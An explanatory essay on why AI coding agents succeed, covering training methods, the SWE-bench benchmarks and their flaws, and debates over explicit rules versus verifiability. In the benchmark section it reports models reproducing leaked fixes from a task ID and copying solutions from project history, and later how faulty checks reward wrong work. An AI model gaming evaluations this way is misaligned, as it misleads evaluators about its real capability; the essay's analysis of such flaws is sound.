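# Why AI coding agents succeed, and whether their success extends beyond coding

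## What a coding agent is and how it is trained

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project. A programmer describes a bug or a desired feature in ordinary English, and the agent changes the program. It works in a loop, reading and editing files, running programs and receiving the results, until it stops with an answer. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents.

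Progress has been fast. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 2,294 real problems from software projects, and the best model solved 1.96% of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Researchers disagree about why coding agents succeed. Some think software suits language models unusually well, because a programming language has explicit rules or because a computer can check the result. Others credit the ordinary software around the model, or think a coding agent is already a general agent that happened to start with code. The answer affects how far the same methods will extend to law, management or science, and it depends on details of how these systems work.

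### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for short strings of characters: a common word, part of a rarer one, a bracket, a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training runs through real documents and, at each position, adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

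$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

To produce text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

This formula applies to Python just as it does to English, since a program is a text file. The sum includes easy predictions, such as a closing bracket, and very hard ones, such as the line that fixes a bug someone described three paragraphs earlier. To lower the loss on the hard ones, the network has to learn something about what programs do.

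Training data for coding agents is plentiful. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, names GitHub, where programmers store and discuss their projects, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow as typical sources. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind the Chinese model family Qwen, describes source code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens of whole projects ("repositories") laid out so that the model can learn how files depend on each other. The team also used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, usually with a discussion of the problem they solve. The team undid each change to recover the earlier code, then made a training document containing the problem in plain language, the faulty code and the edit that a person made, a form in which few professions publish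 their work.

Code is still only part of the training data. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a corpus of 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning given priority early on. A separate phase then raised the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Developers next apply supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction objective but uses a smaller set of good responses, including recordings of successful agent sessions.

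### One bug fix, step by step

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end with a line break. Its username check used a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text or just before a final line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix, which replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` to match only the very end of the text.

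An agent needs tools to make such a repair. The agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) has five: it can view up to 200 lines of a file, replace a range of lines, run a command, run the project's tests and submit its work. The model itself can only output text, so a surrounding program runs the tools, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool, written in an agreed format. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.

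A session on the Django bug might go like this. The first prompt contains the bug report, a description of the tools and the location of the project. The model requests a search for "UsernameValidator", which returns a file path. It requests the file, which contains two validators, one for plain ASCII names and one for names in any alphabet, with the same faulty pattern in each. The model writes two short tests that give each validator a name ending in a line break. Both tests fail, which confirms the bug. The model then corrects the first pattern and runs the tests again. One still fails, with the second validator's name in the error message.

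That message is now part of the prompt, and it makes an edit to the second pattern a far more probable continuation than it was before. The model makes the edit, both tests pass, and the model outputs a plain message with no tool request, which ends the loop. (A strong model would probably have corrected both patterns at once. The detour is there to show what an error message is for.)

Test suites and compilers, which coding agents rely on, are much older than language models. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the project on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, usually with a line number and a reason. Most Python projects have no separate compiling step, but Python reports a missing bracket in much the same way.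 Compilers catch syntax errors and, in many languages, mismatched data types. They would have missed the Django bug because the faulty pattern was legal. Tests catch incorrect behaviour, but only where somebody thought to write a test.

The third is the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer that supplies the model's tools and manages what the model sees. Managing what the model sees matters because a model can process only so many tokens in one call, a limit known as its context window, and the prompt grows with every file and error message. When a session nears the limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session can get lost. Gains from training can also depend on the harness. When the Qwen team trained models on sessions recorded in one harness, the gains did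 not carry over strongly to others.

In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, so the loop can end without a correct fix. Measuring how often agents succeed therefore requires a check that the agent does not control.

### Benchmarks from real repositories

SWE-bench gets that check from the history of open-source software. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests, since a contributor who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept as tasks the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

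For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its change counts as a success only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass (a median of 51 per task) still do. The average project in the set has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix touches about 33 of them, so finding the right place is a large part of the work. The models of 2023 did not work in a loop. A search routine picked out some files, and the model wrote its change from those without running anything.

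The check is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI paid for a human review that narrowed SWE-bench to 500 sounder tasks, called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those tasks that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. One hidden test called a function by a name that wasn't in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Answers had also leaked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the Django bug above, which is one of the 500 tasks, when given only the task's ID.

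OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. After a second audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two. It also reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's change history.

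Of these faults, over-strict tests lower scores by failing good work, while leaked answers and thin tests raise them by passing bad work. If only about 70% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. The rise from solving almost no tasks to solving most of them is too large for these faults alone to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

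### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A project with a known bug and a set of tests can also serve as a training exercise, and developers now build such exercises in bulk. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds them with the same two kinds of test that SWE-bench uses. The Qwen team planted bugs in working code, keeping a bug only if it made existing tests fail and they passed again once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks.

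The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. For chatbots, the score had usually come from a reward model, a second network that had learned to imitate human preferences. RLVR puts a plain program in its place. One round goes as follows:

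1. Draw a task $x$ from the collection.
2. Let the model, written $\pi_\theta$, produce one or more attempts $y$.
3. Run the automatic check on each attempt and record a pass or a fail.
4. Adjust the weights so that passing attempts become more probable, and go back to the start.

The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

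The first term is the average reward, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number (10 in *Tulu 3*). The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets its strength. When *Tulu 3* weakened the penalty, the model drifted further and its average score over a broad range of tasks tended to fall. *Tulu 3* also tried adding a reward model's score to the automatic check, but the results were noisier than with the check alone.

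*Tulu 3* applied this to mathematics and to instructions with checkable constraints. For software, the check is the test suite. In *SWE-World* (2026), the reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, so a fix that fails a single required test gets the same reward as an empty file.

A bare pass or fail leaves open how hard to push. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the answer that much later work on coding agents uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt gets a score relative to its siblings, where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$:

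$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the Django bug eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing one (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two passing attempts more probable and the tokens of the six failures less so. In full, GRPO maximises

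$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio beyond a narrow band in the rewarded direction, so one lucky attempt cannot drag the model far in a single step. Some later recipes, such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the drift penalty to encourage exploration.

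With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula gives each passing attempt a score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts that pass. If only one of eight attempts passes, it scores about +2.65, but if seven pass, each scores only about +0.38, so the method reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so in practice developers discard the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore requires at least one pass and one failure in each group, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) screens out tasks that are too easy or too hard before training starts. The method can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so the earlier training on text and code has to make the first success possible.

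The model also gets little feedback from each attempt. An attempt in *SWE-Universe* can run to 200 rounds of the loop but receives only a single pass or fail at the end. GRPO applies that result equally to every token the model wrote, in both wasted and decisive steps. The training still works given enough tasks. It raised one mid-sized Qwen model's score from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a multi-language version of SWE-bench, though the training tasks were much like those in the benchmark.

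### Time horizon and transfer

Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of how large a job an agent can take on, so researchers use the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or all night. A 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work, and a horizon applies only to the kind of task on which researchers measured it.

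Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning only on GitHub issues. It rewarded the model for how closely its code change resembled the human one, and did not run tests. The model improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a comparison model trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on average. This is transfer, but three of the five were still programming tasks, and the mathematics answers could be checked against a key.

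Training on code can help or hurt a model's mathematics, depending on how the two are combined. *DeepSeekMath* found that a small model did slightly better on a set of competition problems if it trained on code before mathematics than if it trained on general text first (15.3% against 14.4%). When code and mathematics were mixed in one stage, the model did slightly worse than with mathematics alone.

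Coding combines many conditions: the text follows explicit rules, a vast number of problems and their solutions are public, tests can check work without a human judge, developers can copy and reset projects by the thousand, and a harness turns every action and its result into more text. Which of these conditions explain the success of coding agents, and which other kinds of work share them?

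## The view that coding suits language models because its rules are explicit

One explanation for the success of coding agents is that programming languages have explicit rules. A written specification defines which statements are valid and what each one does, and most other work has nothing like it. If this is why coding agents succeed, there is little reason to expect the same success in law or management.

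Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds a version of this view. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that language models work well in coding and mathematics because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". He thinks that elsewhere they mostly retrieve what people have already written. He says that for everyday matters that need common sense, "and certainly planning, they're just never going to get there". LeCun has a stake in the question. His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to language models and had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

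In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that almost every AI breakthrough since the summer of 2025 has been in code or mathematics, which both have highly structured languages and "massive amounts of specialized training data". The results of November 2026 mostly fit this pattern. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists ten days of them, including proofs in complexity theory and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Even the physics on the list is theoretical. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that makes mathematical arguments precise enough for a computer to verify, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Few tasks have more explicit rules. Alexandr Wang,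 who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is hardly superintelligent.

A list of breakthroughs also depends on where companies direct their effort, and they have put a great deal of it into code. The list alone is therefore not enough evidence that coding suits language models, and the view also needs an explanation of why it would.

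### How explicit rules could help

A notice that reads "Customers must be over 18 or have a parent's consent and photo ID" is ambiguous, because it could require ID from everyone or only from those who need a parent's consent. The Python expression `age > 18 or consent and photo_id` has only one reading. In Python, `and` binds more tightly than `or`, so customers over 18 don't need ID. This rule is the same in every Python program, so whatever a model learns about such expressions from one file holds in all the others.

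LeCun's remark about symbols goes further. To solve 2x + 6 = 10, a student writes 2x = 4 and then x = 2. Each line is text that follows from the line before by a rule, and writing the lines is all it takes to solve the equation. A model that reliably predicts the next line can therefore solve it too. LeCun contrasts this with a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but nobody can predict in which direction. People know this from watching things fall, and they rarely write it down.

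LeCun also argues in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, while nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. This is a good reason to expect language models to handle text better than video. But contracts and poems have finite vocabularies too, so LeCun needs the claim about symbols to explain why code would be easier than other text.

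A coding agent can also read almost everything it needs, because source files, error messages and documentation are already text. In a factory or a hospital, as Gamble puts it, text is "often the interface around the work, but not the work itself". A nurse's notes may record that a patient was in pain, but the nurse saw and heard much more than that. LeCun illustrates how much text leaves out by comparing it with vision. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. That comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison overstates how much information vision provides, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Still, people clearly know a lot that was never written down.

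LeCun criticizes agents because he thinks language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is too strong for software, since a model that fixes a bug on the first attempt has in effect predicted what the changed program would do. Coding agents also need such predictions less than most workers do, because they can make an edit, test it and undo it if the tests fail. A nurse can't give a patient a drug just to see what happens.

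Newport also cites the supply of examples, which is a separate explanation. A field could have millions of worked examples and almost no written rules, or the reverse. Code has plenty of both, so the success of coding agents alone can't show which one matters.

### How predictable code is

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured the regularity of code well before coding agents existed. It compared ten Java projects, of about 60,000 to 1.5 million lines each, with a collection of English prose. It used n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in the training text. The measure was cross-entropy, the quantity $L(\theta)$ that training a language model lowers, here averaged over the tokens of unseen text and expressed in bits. A cross-entropy of 8 bits is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 256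 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to that of choosing among four.

For English, the figure was about 10 bits when the model used only the frequency of each token, and just under 8 when it used the preceding tokens. For code, it fell below 2 bits in some cases.

Java's simple grammar is an obvious possible explanation for why Java is more predictable than English, and Hindle and colleagues tested for it using ten Java projects. A model trained on one project always predicted unseen parts of that project better than it predicted the other nine. Since all ten were in the same language, the difference had to come from something other than grammar, such as each project's vocabulary and its usual ways of calling functions. The result shows that programmers' habits make code more predictable, but not how much of the gap between Java and English comes from grammar.

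Rahman later repeated the comparison and found that much of code's apparent predictability comes from the syntax of particular languages. *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?* (2019), a summary of that work, reports that code without its semicolons and braces is only slightly more repetitive than technical English. Calls to standard libraries stayed highly predictable, since programmers tend to open and close a file the same way in any program. However, *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?* (2019) cites strong evidence that simple syntax is not enough to explain the repetition. The two findings are compatible if syntax accounts for much of the difference between code and English, and programmers' habits account for the rest.

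If technical English is nearly as predictable as code, that is a problem for the explicit-rules view. It suggests that a narrow subject and shared habits can provide much of the predictability credited to a formal grammar, and contracts or medical notes might have the same advantage. Rules alone also don't make text predictable. A program that generated random legal Python statements would obey every rule of the language, but its output would be very hard to predict. Hindle and colleagues similarly argue that programming languages are flexible in theory, but the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive.

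Predictability also falls short of competence, since a low average can hide the few hard tokens on which a bug fix depends.

### Three meanings of "structured"

People who call coding "structured" may mean that written rules fix which outputs are valid, that the model has access to those rules, or that a program can judge the result. A task can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a program can score a sales forecast once the month is over, even though no set of rules produces a good forecast. Python's rules determine how a program will behave on every possible input, but a test suite tries only a few of those inputs.

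| Work | Do written rules fix the valid outputs? | Does the model have the rules? | Can a program judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes for the language, no for what the software should do | Yes, in manuals and examples | Largely, with compilers and tests |
| Chess | Yes | Yes, they fill a few pages | Yes at the end of a game, less easily for a single move |
| Translation | No, nobody has written out all the rules of English or Tamil | In part, from grammars and dictionaries | Roughly, by comparison with a human translation |
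| Legal drafting | In part, but lawyers dispute what the rules mean | Mostly, in public statutes and cases | Only details, such as whether a cited case exists |
| Nursing | In part, through protocols and dose limits | The protocols, but little of what nurses learn at the bedside | Only details, such as whether a dose is within its limit |

Chess rates as more structured than coding on every count. Legal drafting and nursing look alike in the table, even though a contract is text and most of a nurse's work isn't. That difference matters a great deal to LeCun, but not to someone who cares only about rules.

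Language models are trained on manuals that state Python's rules and on a vast number of programs that follow them. Developers do not build the grammar into the model, and it can still output code that breaks the rules. Hindle and colleagues recall that researchers who tried to process human language with hand-written grammars in the 1960s made slow progress, and that the field advanced rapidly in the 1980s when it turned to statistics from real text. Modern language models also take the statistical approach. If explicit rules help them, they probably do so by making the training text consistent, or by letting a compiler or test catch mistakes.

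A different explanation is that coding agents succeed because their mistakes can be caught automatically, and LeCun himself gives part of it. In his conversation with Manyika, he points out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own output, while most other answers need a person to rate them. The Riemann proof fits both explanations, since Lean has both explicit rules and a perfect check.

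### Deciding what the software should do

One objection is that much of software work follows no explicit rules. Python's rules don't determine whether a username may end in a line break. In the Django bug, the faulty pattern and the corrected one were both legal, and somebody had to decide that only one of them was right. Larger decisions, such as what to build, are even less governed by explicit rules. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, posted a passage saying that people who learn they can now create any app instantly say they need to think of an idea, but then forget about it because "most people's problems are not software-shaped".

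Defenders of the view can reply that agents leave this part to people. Fowler's *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, and now directs agents that write it. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* says that software engineers now mainly check and maintain AI-written code. LeCun expects the same in science. He compares the scientist to a PhD adviser and the AI to a student, and says that people will still tell the machines what to work on. VentureBeat reports that in the mathematics of November 2026, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

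This works for the large decisions, but small ones are part of almost every task. Bug reports are written in ordinary English and usually leave something out. The agent in the Django example had to work out that a complaint about usernames applied to two validators. SWE-bench tasks begin with reports of this kind, and agents now solve most tasks on its harder successor. They must be fairly good at guessing what people want, at least when the surrounding code contains clues, and Python's grammar doesn't help with that. The explicit-rules view can explain why agents easily turn a clear intention into code, but fixing bugs also requires working out what the intention is.

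### What the view predicts

In its simplest form, the view implies that language models do better at tasks whose rules are more completely written down. They should do best at formal proofs and at puzzles whose rules fit on a page, and struggle with translation, where nobody can write down all the rules. Within software, they should do worse as requests get vaguer. Newport's engineers complain about hidden bugs, but a bug in a working feature is a different failure from misreading a vague request.

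LeCun's version makes no such prediction about translation, which is also work on symbols. His predictions concern planning, unfamiliar problems and the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" with video or industrial sensors. He said in Seoul that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (2026). A language model that reliably planned long projects outside software, or ran a chemical plant from its sensor readings, would be strong evidence against his view. He predicts that the industry will recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

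Newport's emphasis on data leads him to a milder forecast. In *AI Reality Check*, on his podcast, Newport (2026) called language models great for text-based work and, with reservations about planning, for programming. He expects that, if LeCun is right, other fields will get useful tools comparable to Claude Code within one to three years, but without mass automation. A good agent for accountants would therefore be a poor test of who is right, since Newport and his opponents would both expect one. A better test is whether each field needs its own large supply of examples or whether skill learned on code carries over.

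In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argues that the skill of coding agents failed to generalise that year. Many in the industry had expected it to, but no equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other kinds of work. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. But a drop-down menu is also software with completely explicit rules, so the example fits poorly with the view that coding suits language models because its rules are explicit. One year of disappointing products is also weak evidence of a lasting limit, since scores on a hard coding benchmark could more than triple in eight months.

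## The view that coding suits them because its results can be checked

Another explanation for the success of coding agents is that a computer can check their work, which lets models practise. Its best-known advocate is Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and worked on Tesla's Autopilot. In *Verifiability*, he argues that the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was to ask whether a person could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. He writes that this older kind of software "easily automates what you can specify". Developers of a neural network choose an objective instead of writing down the steps, and training searches for weights that score well on it, so the network can automate "what you can verify".

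Karpathy says a model can practice a task only if the task is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Fixing a bug meets all three conditions, because a program can restore the project's files, thousands of attempts can run in parallel, and tests can score each one. By contrast, a lawyer negotiating a merger gets one attempt, which takes months, and no program can determine afterwards whether better terms were available.

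These conditions also suggest why ChatGPT Agent might fail at a drop-down menu, even though the menu's rules are completely explicit. A model can't practise thousands of times on a company's live website, so developers would first have to build a copy.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), made a similar claim. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

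1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the check can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Coding only partly meets the conditions that make results easy to check. Large test suites can take much longer than a few seconds, OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found plenty of noise, and pass-or-fail results don't rank two programs that both pass. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on a problem that fits better, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and the smaller of two valid arrangements is better. AlphaEvolve also needs only one good answer, which doesn't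 have to help with any other problem.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that researchers prefer to build benchmarks they can score. The benchmarks therefore show that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but they include too few hard-to-check tasks to show that AI does worse on those.

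The words "possible to solve" also matter, because an answer can be easy to check but practically impossible to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, where checking an answer takes a split second. This task meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, since a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. A model that guessed at factors would never succeed, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

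### Scoring results without knowing the rules

If a program can score the results of a task, nobody needs to know the task's rules to train a network on it. One of Karpathy's examples is the time people spend watching videos. No one can write down what makes a video hard to turn off, but a website can measure how long people watch and train a network to recommend videos that keep them watching.

A task can also have explicit rules and still be hard to check. Python's rules determine whether some input to a program would let an attacker in, but experts may need weeks to find that input and may miss it.

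The two views lead to different predictions within software. Python's rules are the same in a project with thousands of tests and a project with none. If explicit rules explain the success of coding agents, the tests should make little difference. If being able to check results explains it, agents should do much better in the project with tests.

### Checks in training and during the work

Checks help an agent both in training and while it works. In training, RLVR makes the model more likely to produce attempts that pass. While working, the agent can see that a test has failed and try again. Some tasks can be checked only in training. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, contrasts a coding task that comes with its own test cases with competition mathematics, where developers have an answer key for the training problems. The model has no key when it faces a new competition problem.

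A simple calculation shows how much checks can help during the work. Suppose that a job has twenty steps, that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and that one wrong step ruins the job. The agent completes the job with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Now suppose that a check after each step catches 90% of errors and that the agent can retry once. The probability that a step ends up right is

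$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.99275.$$

The first term is the chance that a step is right the first time, and the second is the chance that the check catches an error and the retry fixes it. The chance of getting all twenty steps right is $0.99275^{20}$, or about 86%. The agent finishes more than twice as many jobs as before, although it is no more accurate on each attempt.

The calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The second assumption is optimistic, because a model that misunderstood a step once will often misunderstand it again. If only half of retries succeeded, the agent would finish 57% of jobs.

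*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from a mathematics benchmark. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. With its actual success rates on individual problems, the figure is only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

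Coding agents' retries are better than this because error messages often show where the fault is, as the second validator's name did in the Django example.

### What a faulty check costs

Tests also pass some incorrect programs. Suppose that an attempt is right with probability $p$, that right attempts always pass, and that a wrong attempt passes with probability $f$. An accepted answer is then right with probability

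$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, so $f = 0.1$. If the agent is right 30% of the time, 81% of its accepted answers are right. If it is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to 34%. In 1,000 attempts, the weaker agent produces 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones, and 95 of the wrong ones pass. The check is equally good in both cases, but the weaker agent submits many more wrong answers.

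More attempts don't solve this. With a perfect check, the weaker agent would find a right answer within 100 attempts 99% of the time. With the faulty check, it stops at the first answer that passes, which is right only 34% of the time, however many attempts it is allowed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They let models make many attempts at each task in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, then ran the programs that passed the original tests on a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs failed the larger set. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited retries. In one task, a program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but an accepted program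 also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the mistake because they used only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when an agent should stop trying. When they assumed that a bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing were free. Programs for the easy tasks pass within a few attempts. The remaining tasks are hard, so $p$ is low, and a program that finally passes is quite likely to be wrong.

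These were 2024 models, and tasks with especially poor tests caused much of the effect. Today's agents have a much higher $p$, so if $f$ stayed the same, an answer that passed the same tests would be more likely to be right. But on three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models pass more often, which means $f$ rises too. In a made-up example, if $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while $f$ triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 81% to 93%. If $f$ had stayed at 0.1, the share would have risen to 98%.

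Adding more checks helps less than one might expect, because the checks often make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that in one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A similar problem arises when an agent writes its own tests. If the model in the Django example had misread the bug report, its tests would have checked for the wrong behaviour, and its faulty fix would have passed. *Verification Trap* (2026) chose among 64 candidate programs using tests that shared a false premise with the code. Going from 5 tests to 30 made almost no difference to how often a wrong program was chosen on one benchmark, and only a modest difference on another.

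Checks also reject correct work. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common scoring program for school mathematics problems that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. It marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. While an agent is working on a task, a wrongly rejected answer usually leads only to another attempt. In training, wrongly rejecting good work and wrongly accepting bad work both do more lasting harm. This scoring program would reward a model for using the phrase as well as for getting the mathematics right, and a check that passes bad code would reinforce the behavior that produced it.

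### The port of Bun

The view that coding agents succeed because their results can be checked should apply best to a port, in which programmers rewrite a program in another language. The old program and its tests already define what the new one should do.

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such crashes. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Sumner, used Claude to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, as he explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has a reason to present the port favourably.

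Sumner spent about three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults in it. None of the first draft worked. When the agents first tried to compile it as separate packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they used as a to-do list.

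The team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they ran on the Rust version without changes. They make over a million comparisons between expected and actual results. In the first run on the project's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and by the end every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The model's use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

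The 972 failures came after the code compiled, so following Rust's rules was far from enough. The agents needed the tests to find where the new program behaved differently from the original. But they also had the original Zig code to copy from, and we can't tell from the port how much the tests and the Zig code each helped.

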